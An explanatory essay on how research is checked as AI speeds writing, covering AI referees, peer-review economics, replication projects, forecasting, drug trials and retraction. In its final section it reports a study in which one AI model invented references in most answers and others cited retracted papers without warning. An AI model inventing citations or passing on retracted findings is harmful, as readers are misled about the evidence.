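An AI referee may have the same blind spots as an AI author. If a model writes a false step because the step resembles many true ones in its training data, a similar model may accept it for the same reason. Human referees have this problem too, as Voevodsky's readers showed, but there are many different mathematicians and only a few leading AI models.

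Over a quarter of arXiv papers began acknowledging AI use in August and September 2026, and errors in those papers may have been harder for GPT-6.1 Sol to find. Gehrunger offers this as a partial explanation for the fall in major errors.

This does not seem to be the whole explanation. If a quarter of the later papers were AI-written, the model missed every major error in them, and nothing else had changed, the reported rate would have fallen from about 6 percent to about 4.5 percent. It fell to 1.5 percent. Unacknowledged AI use could account for some of the difference, and so could chance, with only two papers in the later count. Still, the figures fit better with authors checking their drafts.

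Masullo's draft doesn't help settle the question, because he wrote it without AI. A direct test would be to take correct proofs by people and by AI models, plant the same kinds of error in both, and compare how many an AI referee finds in each. The planted errors should include some that AI models have made, because a researcher's invented errors might be too easy to spot.

Until someone runs such a test, an editor can reduce the risk by using referees that differ from the author. A model from another developer differs somewhat, though developers train their models on much of the same text. A proof assistant such as Lean differs much more. Its kernel checks each step against fixed rules and is not trained on text, so it rejects a step that only looks right.

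### Why cheaper papers can lead to less knowledge

The backlog calculation treats all papers alike, as if the only trouble were that there are too many. Achim's economic model of peer review locates the trouble elsewhere, in editors' difficulty telling good papers from bad ones. It involves three kinds of people:

- Researchers know how good their own work is, but nobody else does at first. They choose how ambitious a paper to write, which Achim calls its scope.
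- An editor sees the scope and decides how deeply reviewers should examine the paper.
- Reviewers volunteer their time, and give more of it when they expect it to establish more science.

In the model, a paper with more scope can contribute more, and a deeper review establishes more of that contribution, but both take reviewers' time. Establishing anything worthwhile takes unlimited time when the paper is very ambitious or the review is very deep.

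A paper's scope helps an editor judge its quality because weaker researchers find ambitious papers hard to produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weaker researcher would gain 5 from having a paper reviewed as strong work, but producing a convincing imitation takes effort equivalent to 6, so the researcher doesn't try. If AI halves that effort to 3, the imitation becomes worth producing.

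The editor could demand twice the scope, which might bring the cost back to 6, but reviewers would then have much more to read. As production gets cheaper still, the editor has to keep demanding more, until separating the two groups would take more time than reviewers have.

The editor can instead make imitation less rewarding by reviewing strong papers less thoroughly than they deserve and weak papers more thoroughly. This shifts reviewers' time to work that contributes less. When reviewers notice that their effort achieves less, they review less, which worsens the shortage of review time.

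Achim's main result is that, beyond some point, making research cheaper to produce cannot increase the knowledge that review establishes or the time reviewers give, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. Both fall when the need to deter imitation still leaves the editor worse off. The decline can stop if the editor stops trying to tell the groups apart and treats their papers alike.

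If the editor could see quality directly, making research easier to produce would never reduce either amount and might increase both. This is a good argument for formal proofs, because a Lean check can confirm that a result is correct before a reviewer spends any time on the paper. The check doesn't show whether the result is important, so an editor could still receive many correct theorems that nobody needs.

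Some evidence supports the model's premise. Achim cites a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that more sophisticated writing was associated with better publication prospects in manuscripts people wrote unaided, but with worse prospects in those written with the help of language models, so an editor who still treats polished prose as a sign of quality would now be choosing the wrong papers.

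The model doesn't predict when the decline begins, and nobody has measured whether any field has reached that point. It also assumes the editor has little information, whereas real editors can look at an author's record or ask for data and code. Achim agrees that better screening before review and tools that save reviewers time would help. Even if review yielded less knowledge, society would not necessarily be worse off, because making research easier to produce also saves researchers a great deal of effort.

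### How institutions ration attention

The simplest response to a backlog is to accept fewer papers. Submissions to arXiv rose by 14 percent in 2025, to 284,486. The server has since capped individual submissions, as Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*. It already required survey articles in computer science to pass peer review first.

A cap on how many papers each author can post is easy to enforce because nobody has to judge a paper to apply it. It also makes authors choose among their own papers, and they usually know which ones are best. But someone with only bad papers can still post up to the limit, and an honest author with an unusually productive year has to hold good work back and may lose credit for it if someone else posts the same result first.

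The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading theoretical computer science conference, has gone further for its 2027 meeting. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers each. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

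The limit of five papers per author did not keep the total down. The two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. With the same number of reviewers, each paper would get less than half as much attention. There might have been more papers without the limit, but it has no effect on the many authors who submit only one or two.

The video is a better answer to the problem Achim describes, because making one is easy for authors who understand their work and harder for those who don't. An author can still read aloud a script written by an AI model. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, but asking them would take more of the reviewers' time.

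These rules also burden honest authors. Making a video takes time, and it is harder for people who are not comfortable speaking English. Public submission gives authors a reason to be careful and lets outsiders report errors, but it also makes rejected papers public. Reviewers who see names on papers may favor people they have heard of, which is bad for a student with a good first result.

Submission fees could also ration attention. Achim finds that charging more for papers with broader scope can discourage imitation. In an example with two types of researcher, such a fee gives the same outcome as if the editor knew each researcher's quality, provided that papers take few enough resources to produce. But ambitious work would incur the highest fees, even when the researcher has no grant to pay them.

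None of these measures would have stopped OpenAI's October release, because the company published the papers in its own online repository. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had helped to assemble made a request that would have affected the release. According to TechSpot, the group asked AI developers to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed some of the group's advice on publication but refused this request, saying it needs such tests to develop its tools for scientists.

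## Replication and the years it takes

A proof assistant can check a theorem because the code contains everything the conclusion depends on, but a laboratory finding depends on things outside the paper, such as a batch of cells, a strain of mouse or the people who volunteered. In one attempt to repeat a cancer experiment, the team injected mice with tumor cells engineered to glow, so that they could start the drug once the glow reached a set brightness. The cells glowed strongly in the dish, but the team detected no glow in the mice, even though the mice fell ill. They had to select brighter cells and run a pilot study to work out a new timetable. Nobody could have found this problem by reading the original paper.

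A reproduction reuses the original data, and a robustness check applies other reasonable analyses to the same data, so neither can show whether a finding holds beyond the original sample. Only a replication can, because it uses different data. AI can do a reproduction or a robustness check in hours if it has the data. It can also help plan a replication, but in a mouse study of cancer, for example, researchers still have to wait for the tumors to grow.

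### Rerunning the analysis

The largest recent test of all three was SCORE, a social and behavioral science program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA. It began in 2019, involved 865 researchers and reported its main results in April 2026, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). It examined papers published from 2009 to 2018.

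The reproduction team could obtain data for 24 percent of 600 papers. They tested 143 papers and reproduced the published result exactly in 54 percent of them and at least approximately in 74 percent. The exact rate was 77 percent when the authors had shared both data and code, and 11 percent when the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census.

For the robustness check, at least five analysts worked independently on each of 100 papers. About 74 percent of their analyses reached the original conclusion, 24 percent were inconclusive and 2 percent reached the opposite conclusion.

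Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave similar work to an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7. For each of 180 studies from SCORE, the model received the paper, the data and one claim to test, and wrote and ran its own analysis five times. It produced a usable estimate for 169 studies and reached the original conclusion in 80 percent of them. It matched the effect size much less often, coming within 0.05 of the published Cohen's d (the gap between two groups in units of the spread within them) in only 24 percent of studies.

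People had also reanalyzed 84 of these studies, in a project that took several years. On this subset, the model agreed with the original conclusion 95 percent of the time and the human analysts 83 percent. The higher rate doesn't make the model the better checker, because the people were free to choose their own methods, while the model was instructed to test the claim using the paper, as Holtdirk and colleagues point out. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the published effects but only 0.11 with the human reanalyses, so it may have been repeating the original authors' choices, including any mistakes. A journal could sensibly use such a system to flag results that the model cannot recover, but it should be more cautious about treating agreement as a reason for confidence.

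### Four replication projects

| Field | Period | Completed | Statistically significant in the original direction | Range across yes-or-no criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2011 to 2015 | 100 studies | 36% of studies | 36–68% |
| Cancer biology | 2013 to 2021 | 50 of 193 planned experiments | 43% of positive effects | 18–79% |
| Biomedicine in Brazil | 2018 to 2026 | 45 of 60 planned experiments, with valid data | 20% of experiments | 20–44% |
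| Social and behavioral sciences (SCORE) | 2019 to 2026 | 164 papers | 49% of papers | 29–75% |

A result is conventionally called statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5 percent of the time when there is no real effect.

For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. Its 270 contributors consulted the original authors and registered their plans before collecting data. Of the 97 studies that had originally reported a positive result, 35 replicated when judged by statistical significance. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 in the original studies to 0.20 in the replications. About half of the cognitive studies replicated, compared with only a quarter of those in social psychology.

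Replication went more slowly in cancer biology. Errington, Denis and colleagues set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and finished 50, as they report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (2021). They could not write a complete protocol for any of the 193 from the published paper alone. For 68 percent of the experiments they never obtained the original data, even in summary form, and for 32 percent the original authors were no help or did not reply. Journal reviewers approved plans for 87 experiments, and laboratories started 76. Two thirds of those needed changes to the approved protocol, and the laboratories could make the changes in full in only 41 percent of those cases.

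Some obstacles were administrative or financial. One group of authors agreed to share a piece of engineered DNA, but the institutions had not completed the paperwork after more than a year, so the replicating team remade it from scratch. Costs also rose, and the project dropped some workable experiments to pay for others that were further along. The final cost was about $53,000 per experiment.

*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper, reports the results. Among positive effects, the median effect in the replications was 85 percent smaller than in the originals. If the original results had been accurate, about 87 percent of the replications should have reached significance, given their sample sizes, but only 43 percent did. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures. The 50 completed experiments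 may not represent the 193, though, and the other 143 might have done better or worse.

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative took a cheaper approach, reported in *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026). It chose 60 experiments that used three common laboratory methods and assigned each to three laboratories, which did not know the original result. The organizers expected results in 2021, according to eLife's *Scientists poised to study reproducibility of Brazilian biomedical research*. The first preprint came in 2025 and the reviewed version in July 2026. Laboratories completed 143 of the 180 planned replications, and a committee that had not seen the results accepted 90 of them as valid.

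Brazil's rates are the lowest of the four, partly because measurements varied far more in the replications than in the original papers, which made real effects harder to detect. Laboratories also disagreed about the same experiment. The coordinators told eLife, in *Reproducibility*, that these laboratories had no stake in the outcome, so some of the failures probably came from the difficulty of the techniques. In psychology, by contrast, critics usually blame selective analysis and publishing only positive results.

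*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. There was no clear difference between disciplines.

All four projects chose mostly or entirely positive results to replicate, which exaggerates the decline. A study that happens to overestimate an effect is more likely to reach significance and be published, so a fair replication will tend to find a smaller effect even if the original researchers did everything right.

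### Why the criteria disagree

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 yes-or-no criteria to the same replications and got success rates from 29 to 75 percent. To see how this can happen, suppose an original study measured an effect of 0.50 with a standard error (typical random error) of 0.20, and a larger replication found 0.15 with a standard error of 0.10. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.11 to 0.89 for the original and from about −0.05 to 0.35 for the replication.

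- Is the effect in the same direction? Yes.
- Is the replication statistically significant? No, because its interval includes zero.
- Does the replication's interval contain the original effect? No, 0.50 is too high.
- Does the original's interval contain the replication effect? Yes, just.
- Are the two studies significant when combined? Yes. Weighting each by its precision gives 0.22 with a standard error of 0.09.

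The same experiment has replicated by three criteria and failed by two, and none of these results is a mistake. An imprecise original study has a wide interval, which makes the fourth criterion easy to pass. Combining the studies counts the original evidence again, which is reasonable only if the original result would have been published regardless of what it showed.

An institution should therefore choose the criterion that fits its decision. A theorist who needs to know whether an effect exists can look at significance, but a health service deciding whether a treatment is worth its price needs to know the size of the effect. An effect of 0.15 may not justify a purchase that an effect of 0.50 would have justified.

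Even a clear failure to replicate doesn't prove the original claim wrong. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as its subject matter. A team repeating it years later could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on what the original claim was about. A successful replication can also mislead if both studies use the same faulty measure.

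### Forecasting instead of replicating

A forecast of whether a study will replicate can be ready in days. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts on the result. If a contract pays $1 when the study replicates, a price of 60 cents implies a 60 percent chance. SCORE ran prediction markets and structured group discussions among experts. By their best measures, the markets were right 78 percent of the time and the discussion groups 76 percent. In Brazil, researchers' predictions were among the best guides to which experiments would replicate.

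*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (2026), by Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, reports less encouraging results. Market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with outcomes, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69. For survey answers the correlation was 0.26, which could easily be chance. The researchers concluded that people learn much more from running the replication than from either kind of forecast.

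SCORE also commissioned three automated forecasting systems. Their forecasts matched expert opinion to some extent but did not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026, *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*).

Newer systems do better. In a follow-up contest, teams gave each claim a probability of replicating. The organizers used the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, none of the ten teams in the first round beat 0.25. The organizers then released the first-round outcomes as training data, and all 15 teams in the second round beat it. The center wants scores consistently below 0.20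 before it regards automated forecasting as a practical answer. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites recent work in which pooled forecasts from language models matched or came close to those of human crowds.

A simpler statistical method may do about as well as prediction markets. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compares statistical estimates of 70 studies' chances of replicating with market prices. Both predicted the outcomes well, and the statistical estimates were almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that about 30 percent of studies replicated when the estimate was 30 percent. But a funder can't choose between studies on calibration alone. If half of all findings replicate, an estimate of 50 percent for every study is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which ones will replicate.

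Whether a forecast is accurate enough to act on depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose 50 of 100 findings would replicate, and a forecaster is right about 77 percent of those that would and 77 percent of those that wouldn't. The forecaster will predict that about 50 findings will replicate, and 11 or 12 of those will fail. That is a big improvement over choosing at random for a funder deciding which leads to follow first, but it is still far too many failures for a doctor choosing a treatment.

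These track records also come largely from papers that people wrote before AI could do research. Forecasters may rely on signs of careful work that AI systems can now easily produce, so their accuracy on AI-produced findings should be tested before anyone assumes it is the same.

### From computer output to patients

AI systems can produce empirical papers very quickly when the experiments run on computers. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026) describes a system called FARS that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. Computers can also test such findings on new data about as fast. Medicine has no comparably fast way to test findings, and two drug candidates show what takes so long.

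Researchers at the University of Utah looked for a treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain. They switched off a gene linked to the disease in human cells and treated the cells with 2,100 known compounds. They then used machine learning on microscope images to find compounds that made the cells look healthier. In 2015, after further tests, they reported that two compounds cut the number of lesions in mice by about half.

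The company Recursion developed one of them as REC-994 and in 2022 started a trial with 62 participants and a year of treatment. In September 2024 Recursion announced that the drug appeared safe and that, based on brain scans, lesions might be shrinking in patients on the higher dose. In May 2025 it abandoned the drug because the most important evidence, from following the same patients for longer, had not confirmed the shrinkage. The image analysis was quick, but it took ten years from the published mouse result to learn that the drug probably didn't help.

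Rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has got further. The disease scars the lungs and often kills within five years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to identify a target protein, TNIK, and then to design molecules that block it. The company says it made fewer than 80 molecules and took about 18 months to get from the target to a drug candidate, which it announced in early 2021. The first healthy volunteers took the drug late that year.

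A 12-week trial of 71 patients in China followed, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2025. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can exhale after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 milliliters in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by an average of 20 milliliters in the 17 on placebo. This is encouraging, but the groups were tiny and the figure comes from the best of three dosing schedules. The replication projects are a good reason to expect a smaller benefit in a larger trial.

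Insilico dosed the first patient in that larger trial, a Phase 3 trial, on September 9, 2026. In the company's announcement, the lead investigator expected approval in three to four years if things go well. On that schedule, going from target to approval will have taken 10 or 11 years, with the 18 months of AI-assisted design making up about 15 percent of that time. Even if the design had been instant, the other steps would still have taken most of a decade.

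Failures at this stage burden the people who take part. Errington and colleagues describe eight compounds that had seemed to slow the nerve disease ALS in mice but failed in trials with thousands of participants. A research institute later found no benefit from any of them in the same kind of mouse. A careful replication before the trials might have spared those patients. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, caution against simply demanding more of early research. They compare early research to a diagnostic test for deciding which ideas should go to trial, and nobody knows how often that test rejects a drug that would have worked.

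### What can be shortened

In the cancer project, an average replication took 197 weeks: 30 to design the experiment, 19 for reviewers to approve the plan, 12 to prepare, 90 to run the experiment, 24 to analyze and write up the data, and 22 for final review. If AI cut the design, the analysis and both reviews to a week each, the total would fall by almost half, to 106 weeks, which is still about two years.

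Automation could also cut part of the 90 weeks. Much of that time was spent getting methods to work, and an automated laboratory such as the A-Lab can try many settings quickly. Robots can also record every step, which would help with the missing details that held up all 193 cancer experiments. Written protocols alone will not be enough. In Brazil, laboratories departed from their own registered plans in 95 percent of replications, and the coordinators concluded that teams should have run a pilot experiment before settling on a plan.

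Disease progression is harder to speed up. In earlier trials, patients with pulmonary fibrosis on placebo lost roughly 200 milliliters of lung capacity a year. A drug that halves this loss would preserve about 100 milliliters after a year but only about 23 after 12 weeks. The number of patients needed grows with the inverse square of the difference to be detected, so a 12-week trial would need about 19 times as many patients as a one-year trial if the measurements are equally noisy at both times. For an uncommon disease, recruiting that many could take longer than the nine months saved.

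Adding patients also helps detect rare side effects. In the Chinese trial, 54 people took rentosertib, and a side effect that affects one patient in 100 would have had a 58 percent chance of affecting none of them. A trial of several hundred people would probably reveal it. But harm that takes five years to develop will not appear in a one-year trial of any size. If a regulator allows the drug onto the market before then, as accelerated approval does based on early measurements, the harm will show up in the patients who take it.

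## Retraction and how long false findings stay in use

A failed replication leaves the original paper in the journal, where people can go on citing it. Retraction is meant to prevent that, but it usually comes late. Biomedical papers retracted since January 2024 had typically been in print for about 2.7 years, according to Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*

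### How a retraction happens

Anyone can start the retraction process by reporting a problem to the journal. Reports come from authors, universities and volunteers who search published papers for duplicated images or impossible numbers. The editor asks the authors for an explanation and often for the raw data. If the answer isn't convincing, the editor may ask the authors' university to investigate, because a journal has no power to inspect a laboratory's records. The editor can retract the paper even if the authors object.

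*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) compares the options editors have besides retraction across publishers. Editors can correct a paper or issue an expression of concern, which warns readers while an investigation continues. They can also remove the paper from the publisher's site, whereas a retracted paper normally stays online with a notice explaining what went wrong.

Fear of lawsuits slows editors down. A scientist may sue a journal for retracting a paper, but the person who reported the error is unlikely to sue it for doing nothing, as the lawyer Eugenie Reich points out in Mother Jones' *Why Are So Many Studies Being Retracted?* Some editors never act. According to a letter in The BMJ, journals had retracted only 22 of 157 clinical trials more than five years after researchers questioned them. Systematic reviews, clinical guidelines and consensus statements had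 cited the other 135 trials 1,989 times.

The speed of retraction also depends on the publisher. Oppenlaender found a median delay of 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society that retracts conference papers in bulk, and 1,568 days at PLoS, which publishes mostly in biology and medicine. But about 94 percent of IEEE's retraction notices give little or no information about the reason, so a reader who has used only one of a paper's results can't tell whether that result is affected.

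### What the statistics measure

The 2.7-year median comes from Retraction Watch, a news site whose database of retractions is the most widely used. The median covers only retracted papers, so it excludes the questioned trials that are still in print. It also varies by field. *Retractions in Rheumatology* reports a median of 18 months, with 31 percent of retractions taking more than three years.

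Estimates of the yearly total differ by source. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) used notices from journals' own websites, covering only papers in English and leaving out conference abstracts. It counted over 14,000 notices in 2023, 10,000 in 2024 and 9,000 in 2025. RetractBASE's *2025 insights*, which draws on open databases, counts 6,844 for 2025 and warns that some notices may not have reached those databases yet.

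Much of the 2023 peak in retractions came from one publisher, Hindawi, which was retracting papers from paper mills, businesses that fabricate papers and sell authorship. The fall since then therefore doesn't show that research has become more reliable.

Zhou and colleagues put the overall retraction rate at 0.12 percent of papers published from 2000 to 2024. That is far below the failure rates in the replication projects, partly because journals do not normally retract an honest result for failing to replicate. Many retractions are also for reasons other than a false finding. In *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), the publisher MDPI attributed 43 percent of the retractions of 2025 to paper mills or corrupted peer review, 23 percent to manipulated citations and 15 percent to manipulated images or data.

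Most authors who cite a retracted paper don't mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages that cited a paper after the year of its retraction, and only 5.4 percent acknowledged the retraction. The passages came only from open-access biomedical articles dated May 2019 or earlier. Some authors may have finished writing before the retraction, since a few medical journals take more than two years to publish a manuscript.

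Retraction reduces citations. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. The retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers before retraction, and 0.47 times as many two years after it.

Citations made after retraction are very unevenly spread across papers. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked 397 retracted papers and found that 53 percent had at least one citation from a year or more after retraction. The 397 papers had 2,210 such citations in total, 637 of them to a single paper.

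### Four withdrawn papers

In February 1998, *The Lancet* published a study of 12 children by Andrew Wakefield and 12 co-authors. It suggested a possible link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. In March 2004, ten of the authors withdrew that interpretation after a newspaper revealed that lawyers preparing to sue vaccine makers had funded some of Wakefield's work. The journal retracted the whole paper in February 2010, after Britain's General Medical Council found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly.

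Much of the harm came during those 12 years. The share of two-year-olds in England who had received the vaccine fell from about 92 percent in the mid-1990s to 80 percent in 2003–04. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008. Newspapers and broadcasters spread the claim far beyond the journal's readers, so an earlier retraction might not have prevented all of this harm.

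The partial retraction in 2004 was also easy to miss. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that 38 percent of works citing the paper from 2005 to 2010 noted it. From 2011 to 2018, after the full retraction, 72 percent noted either the partial or the full retraction. The 72 percent figure is far above the 5.4 percent typical of biomedicine, probably because the case was famous.

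The second case, a paper on Alzheimer's disease that *Nature* published in March 2006, affected what researchers in the field chose to study. Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues reported that they had isolated a particular form of the protein amyloid beta from the brains of mice, and that it impaired memory when injected into rats. The paper seemed to identify a specific cause of memory loss, and other papers cited it roughly 2,500 times. In July 2022 *Science* published evidence from the neuroscientist Matthew Schrag that someone had altered the paper's images. *Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024, 18 years after publication, with the agreement of every author except Lesné.

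It is hard to say how far the paper misdirected Alzheimer's research. The theory that amyloid causes the disease is older than the paper and has separate support from genetics. The approved drug lecanemab targets other forms of the protein. The paper probably had the most influence on laboratories looking for small toxic clusters of amyloid, but citation counts don't show how many of those laboratories chose their experiments because of it.

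On May 22, 2020, *The Lancet* published a study that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death in COVID-19 patients. The study claimed to use records of about 96,000 patients from a company called Surgisphere. Three days later the World Health Organization announced that it had paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its international treatment trial. Researchers soon pointed out implausible figures, and Surgisphere refused to give independent auditors its full data. *The Lancet* retracted the study on June 4, 13 days after publishing it, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another study based on Surgisphere data the same day.

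Thirteen days is extremely quick for a retraction, but the policy response was faster. The WHO decided to resume its trial the day before the retraction, though British regulators kept a separate trial of hydroxychloroquine as a preventive drug on hold until the end of June. Britain's RECOVERY trial kept recruiting after its safety committee checked the Surgisphere claim against the trial's own patient data, so its organizers were able to report on June 5 that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients.

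The fourth paper was widely used without passing peer review. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a preprint about an AI tool at a company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the preprint claimed that teams using the tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

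MIT looked into the paper after two of its economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, raised concerns. On May 16, 2025, the university announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the veracity of the research". It had directed the author to ask arXiv to withdraw the preprint, but the author had not done so, so MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn.

The confidential internal review began in early February. On March 27, about seven weeks before MIT went public, the Congressional Research Service published its report citing the paper. Confidentiality protects people from false accusations, but a short notice that the data were under review could have warned readers without accusing anyone.

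### Tracing what depends on a withdrawn claim

In all four cases, people had acted on the claim before it was withdrawn. Someone then has to find each decision or paper that used the claim and work out whether it still stands, because a retraction notice doesn't restart a trial or correct a government report.

As research speeds up, many more papers can come to rely on a false claim before it is retracted. Suppose each paper that makes or relies on the claim leads to k new papers a year that also rely on it, and nobody notices the error. After t years, about e^(kt) − 1 later papers depend on the claim. If retraction takes 2.7 years and k is 0.5, that is about three papers. If AI doubles k to 1 and retraction takes just as long, it is about 14.

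Some papers use information from a retracted paper without citing it. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier study of a single retracted paper. The study followed 35 later papers that had described the retracted paper's methods or results. Another 161 papers cited those 35, and 23 of the 161 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it directly, so a search for direct citations would have missed them.

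Any such search starts with a retraction database. Retraction Watch's is free, and other programs can look papers up in it. But Mohasel Arjomandi found that the October 2026 copy was missing 3,205 papers that PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, marks as retracted. Three quarters of the missing papers had retraction notices from 2024 or later. Publishers' own labels are also incomplete. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found no clear retraction label on any public version of 22 of the 120 papers it examined.

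Citation alerts compare a paper's references with such a database. One, the Feet of Clay Detector, flags published articles that cite retracted work. Mohasel Arjomandi tested whether this kind of flag predicts later retraction, using 10.5 million biomedical papers and the retractions known in January 2024. By October 2026, journals had retracted 0.27 percent of the papers with one retracted reference, compared with 0.035 percent of those with none.

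A flag is therefore a reason to look at a paper, but weak evidence against it. Journals later retracted only nine of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references. Many of the papers with the most such references were reviews, which cite many papers and are rarely retracted. The flag also misses most bad papers, since 84 percent of those that journals later retracted cited no retracted work.

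A paper may cite a study as background or base its whole conclusion on it, and the citation alone doesn't show which. In an invented example, a review averages three studies with effects of 0.40, 0.05 and 0.10, weighted at 50, 30 and 20 percent, and gets about 0.24. If a journal retracts the first study, the average falls to 0.07, and a treatment that looked useful may no longer be worth its cost. If the review had cited the first study only as background, the retraction wouldn't affect its average.

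In June 2026, Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, announced a system for handling retractions that come after a review is published (Cochrane, 2026). According to Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them*, the system looks for retracted studies that contributed results to a review's conclusions and ignores passing references. Just under 1 percent of Cochrane's 9,500 reviews contained at least one such study. Staff put a note on each affected review and ask its authors to work out what changes without the retracted studies.

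Cochrane tried the method on two reviews of fertility treatments. One included four retracted studies, and its authors found that removing them did not change the overall findings. The other included seven retracted studies and two with expressions of concern, and its next update will exclude all nine. The Feet of Clay Detector had flagged the second review in December 2023, but Cochrane took a year to add a note.

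Checking references before publication can't replace this work. CRESS, a French research center, reports on 50 systematic reviews in leading medical journals that included retracted studies. In 74 percent of cases, the review came out before the retraction, so its authors could not have found a retraction notice. Warning authors later often achieves little. When researchers alerted review authors that they had cited retracted trials, 89 percent of the reviews were still uncorrected a year later.

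Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, propose that researchers keep a dependency map while the research is under way, linking each claim to its sources, assumptions and tests. If a test contradicted a claim, everything that depends on the claim would go back for review. AI agents could draft the map, but people would have to check it.

The proposal still needs a trial on real projects, and a missing link in the map would hide a dependency. Lean already tracks dependencies between formal proofs. If someone deletes a theorem, every proof that uses it stops compiling. Written mathematics has no such safeguard, so when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over one sign error, readers of any paper that cited them had to work out the consequences for themselves. The use of a laboratory finding is even harder to trace, because a scientist may choose an experiment because of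 a paper and never record the reason.

### AI tools that repeat retracted findings

AI models can learn a retracted finding from training data that doesn't mention the retraction. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79 percent of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without web access. Each model received the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers retracted before October 2023 and had to classify each paper as retracted or not. The models missed 82 to 88 percent of the retractions, and when they did identify one, they often gave the wrong reason. They rarely classified a paper as retracted when it had not been.

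The models could not make up for this by judging the papers themselves, because they reported errors in too many papers to pick out the ones that deserve retraction. When Thelwall asked them to look for clear errors in ordinary published articles, all three reported errors in most of them. Gemma 3, a Google model, reported errors in at least 97 percent of the articles from seven of the eight journals.

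Tools that can search the web also missed retractions. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the papers, while three tools designed for research did so for none. When asked for an overview of a topic, the tools included between 13 and 53 percent of the retracted papers without a warning.

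Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, gave three models the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in just over 60 percent of them. Grok 3 used retracted papers 69 times and mentioned the retraction in 46 percent of those cases. DeepSeek-V3 used only one, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers, so its low count is not evidence of caution. Because the questions pointed to retracted papers, the models' failure to mention retractions is stronger evidence of a problem than their use of the papers.

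These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may look up retractions more reliably. But even a better model needs information about what has been corrected. Gracia showed five models pairs of passages from European Union laws, one with an error and one with the official correction. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53 percent of the time, little better than guessing. When labels gave the dates and identified the correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99 percent of the time.

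Gracia's test was about law, and the labels were in the question, so labels in training data might work less well. For science, the simplest fix is for the tool to look up every paper it cites in a retraction database before answering. Developers can do this now, because the data are public. But a lookup finds only retractions already issued. In 2021, it would have found no retraction notice for the 2006 Alzheimer's paper, because *Nature* did not retract the paper until 2024.

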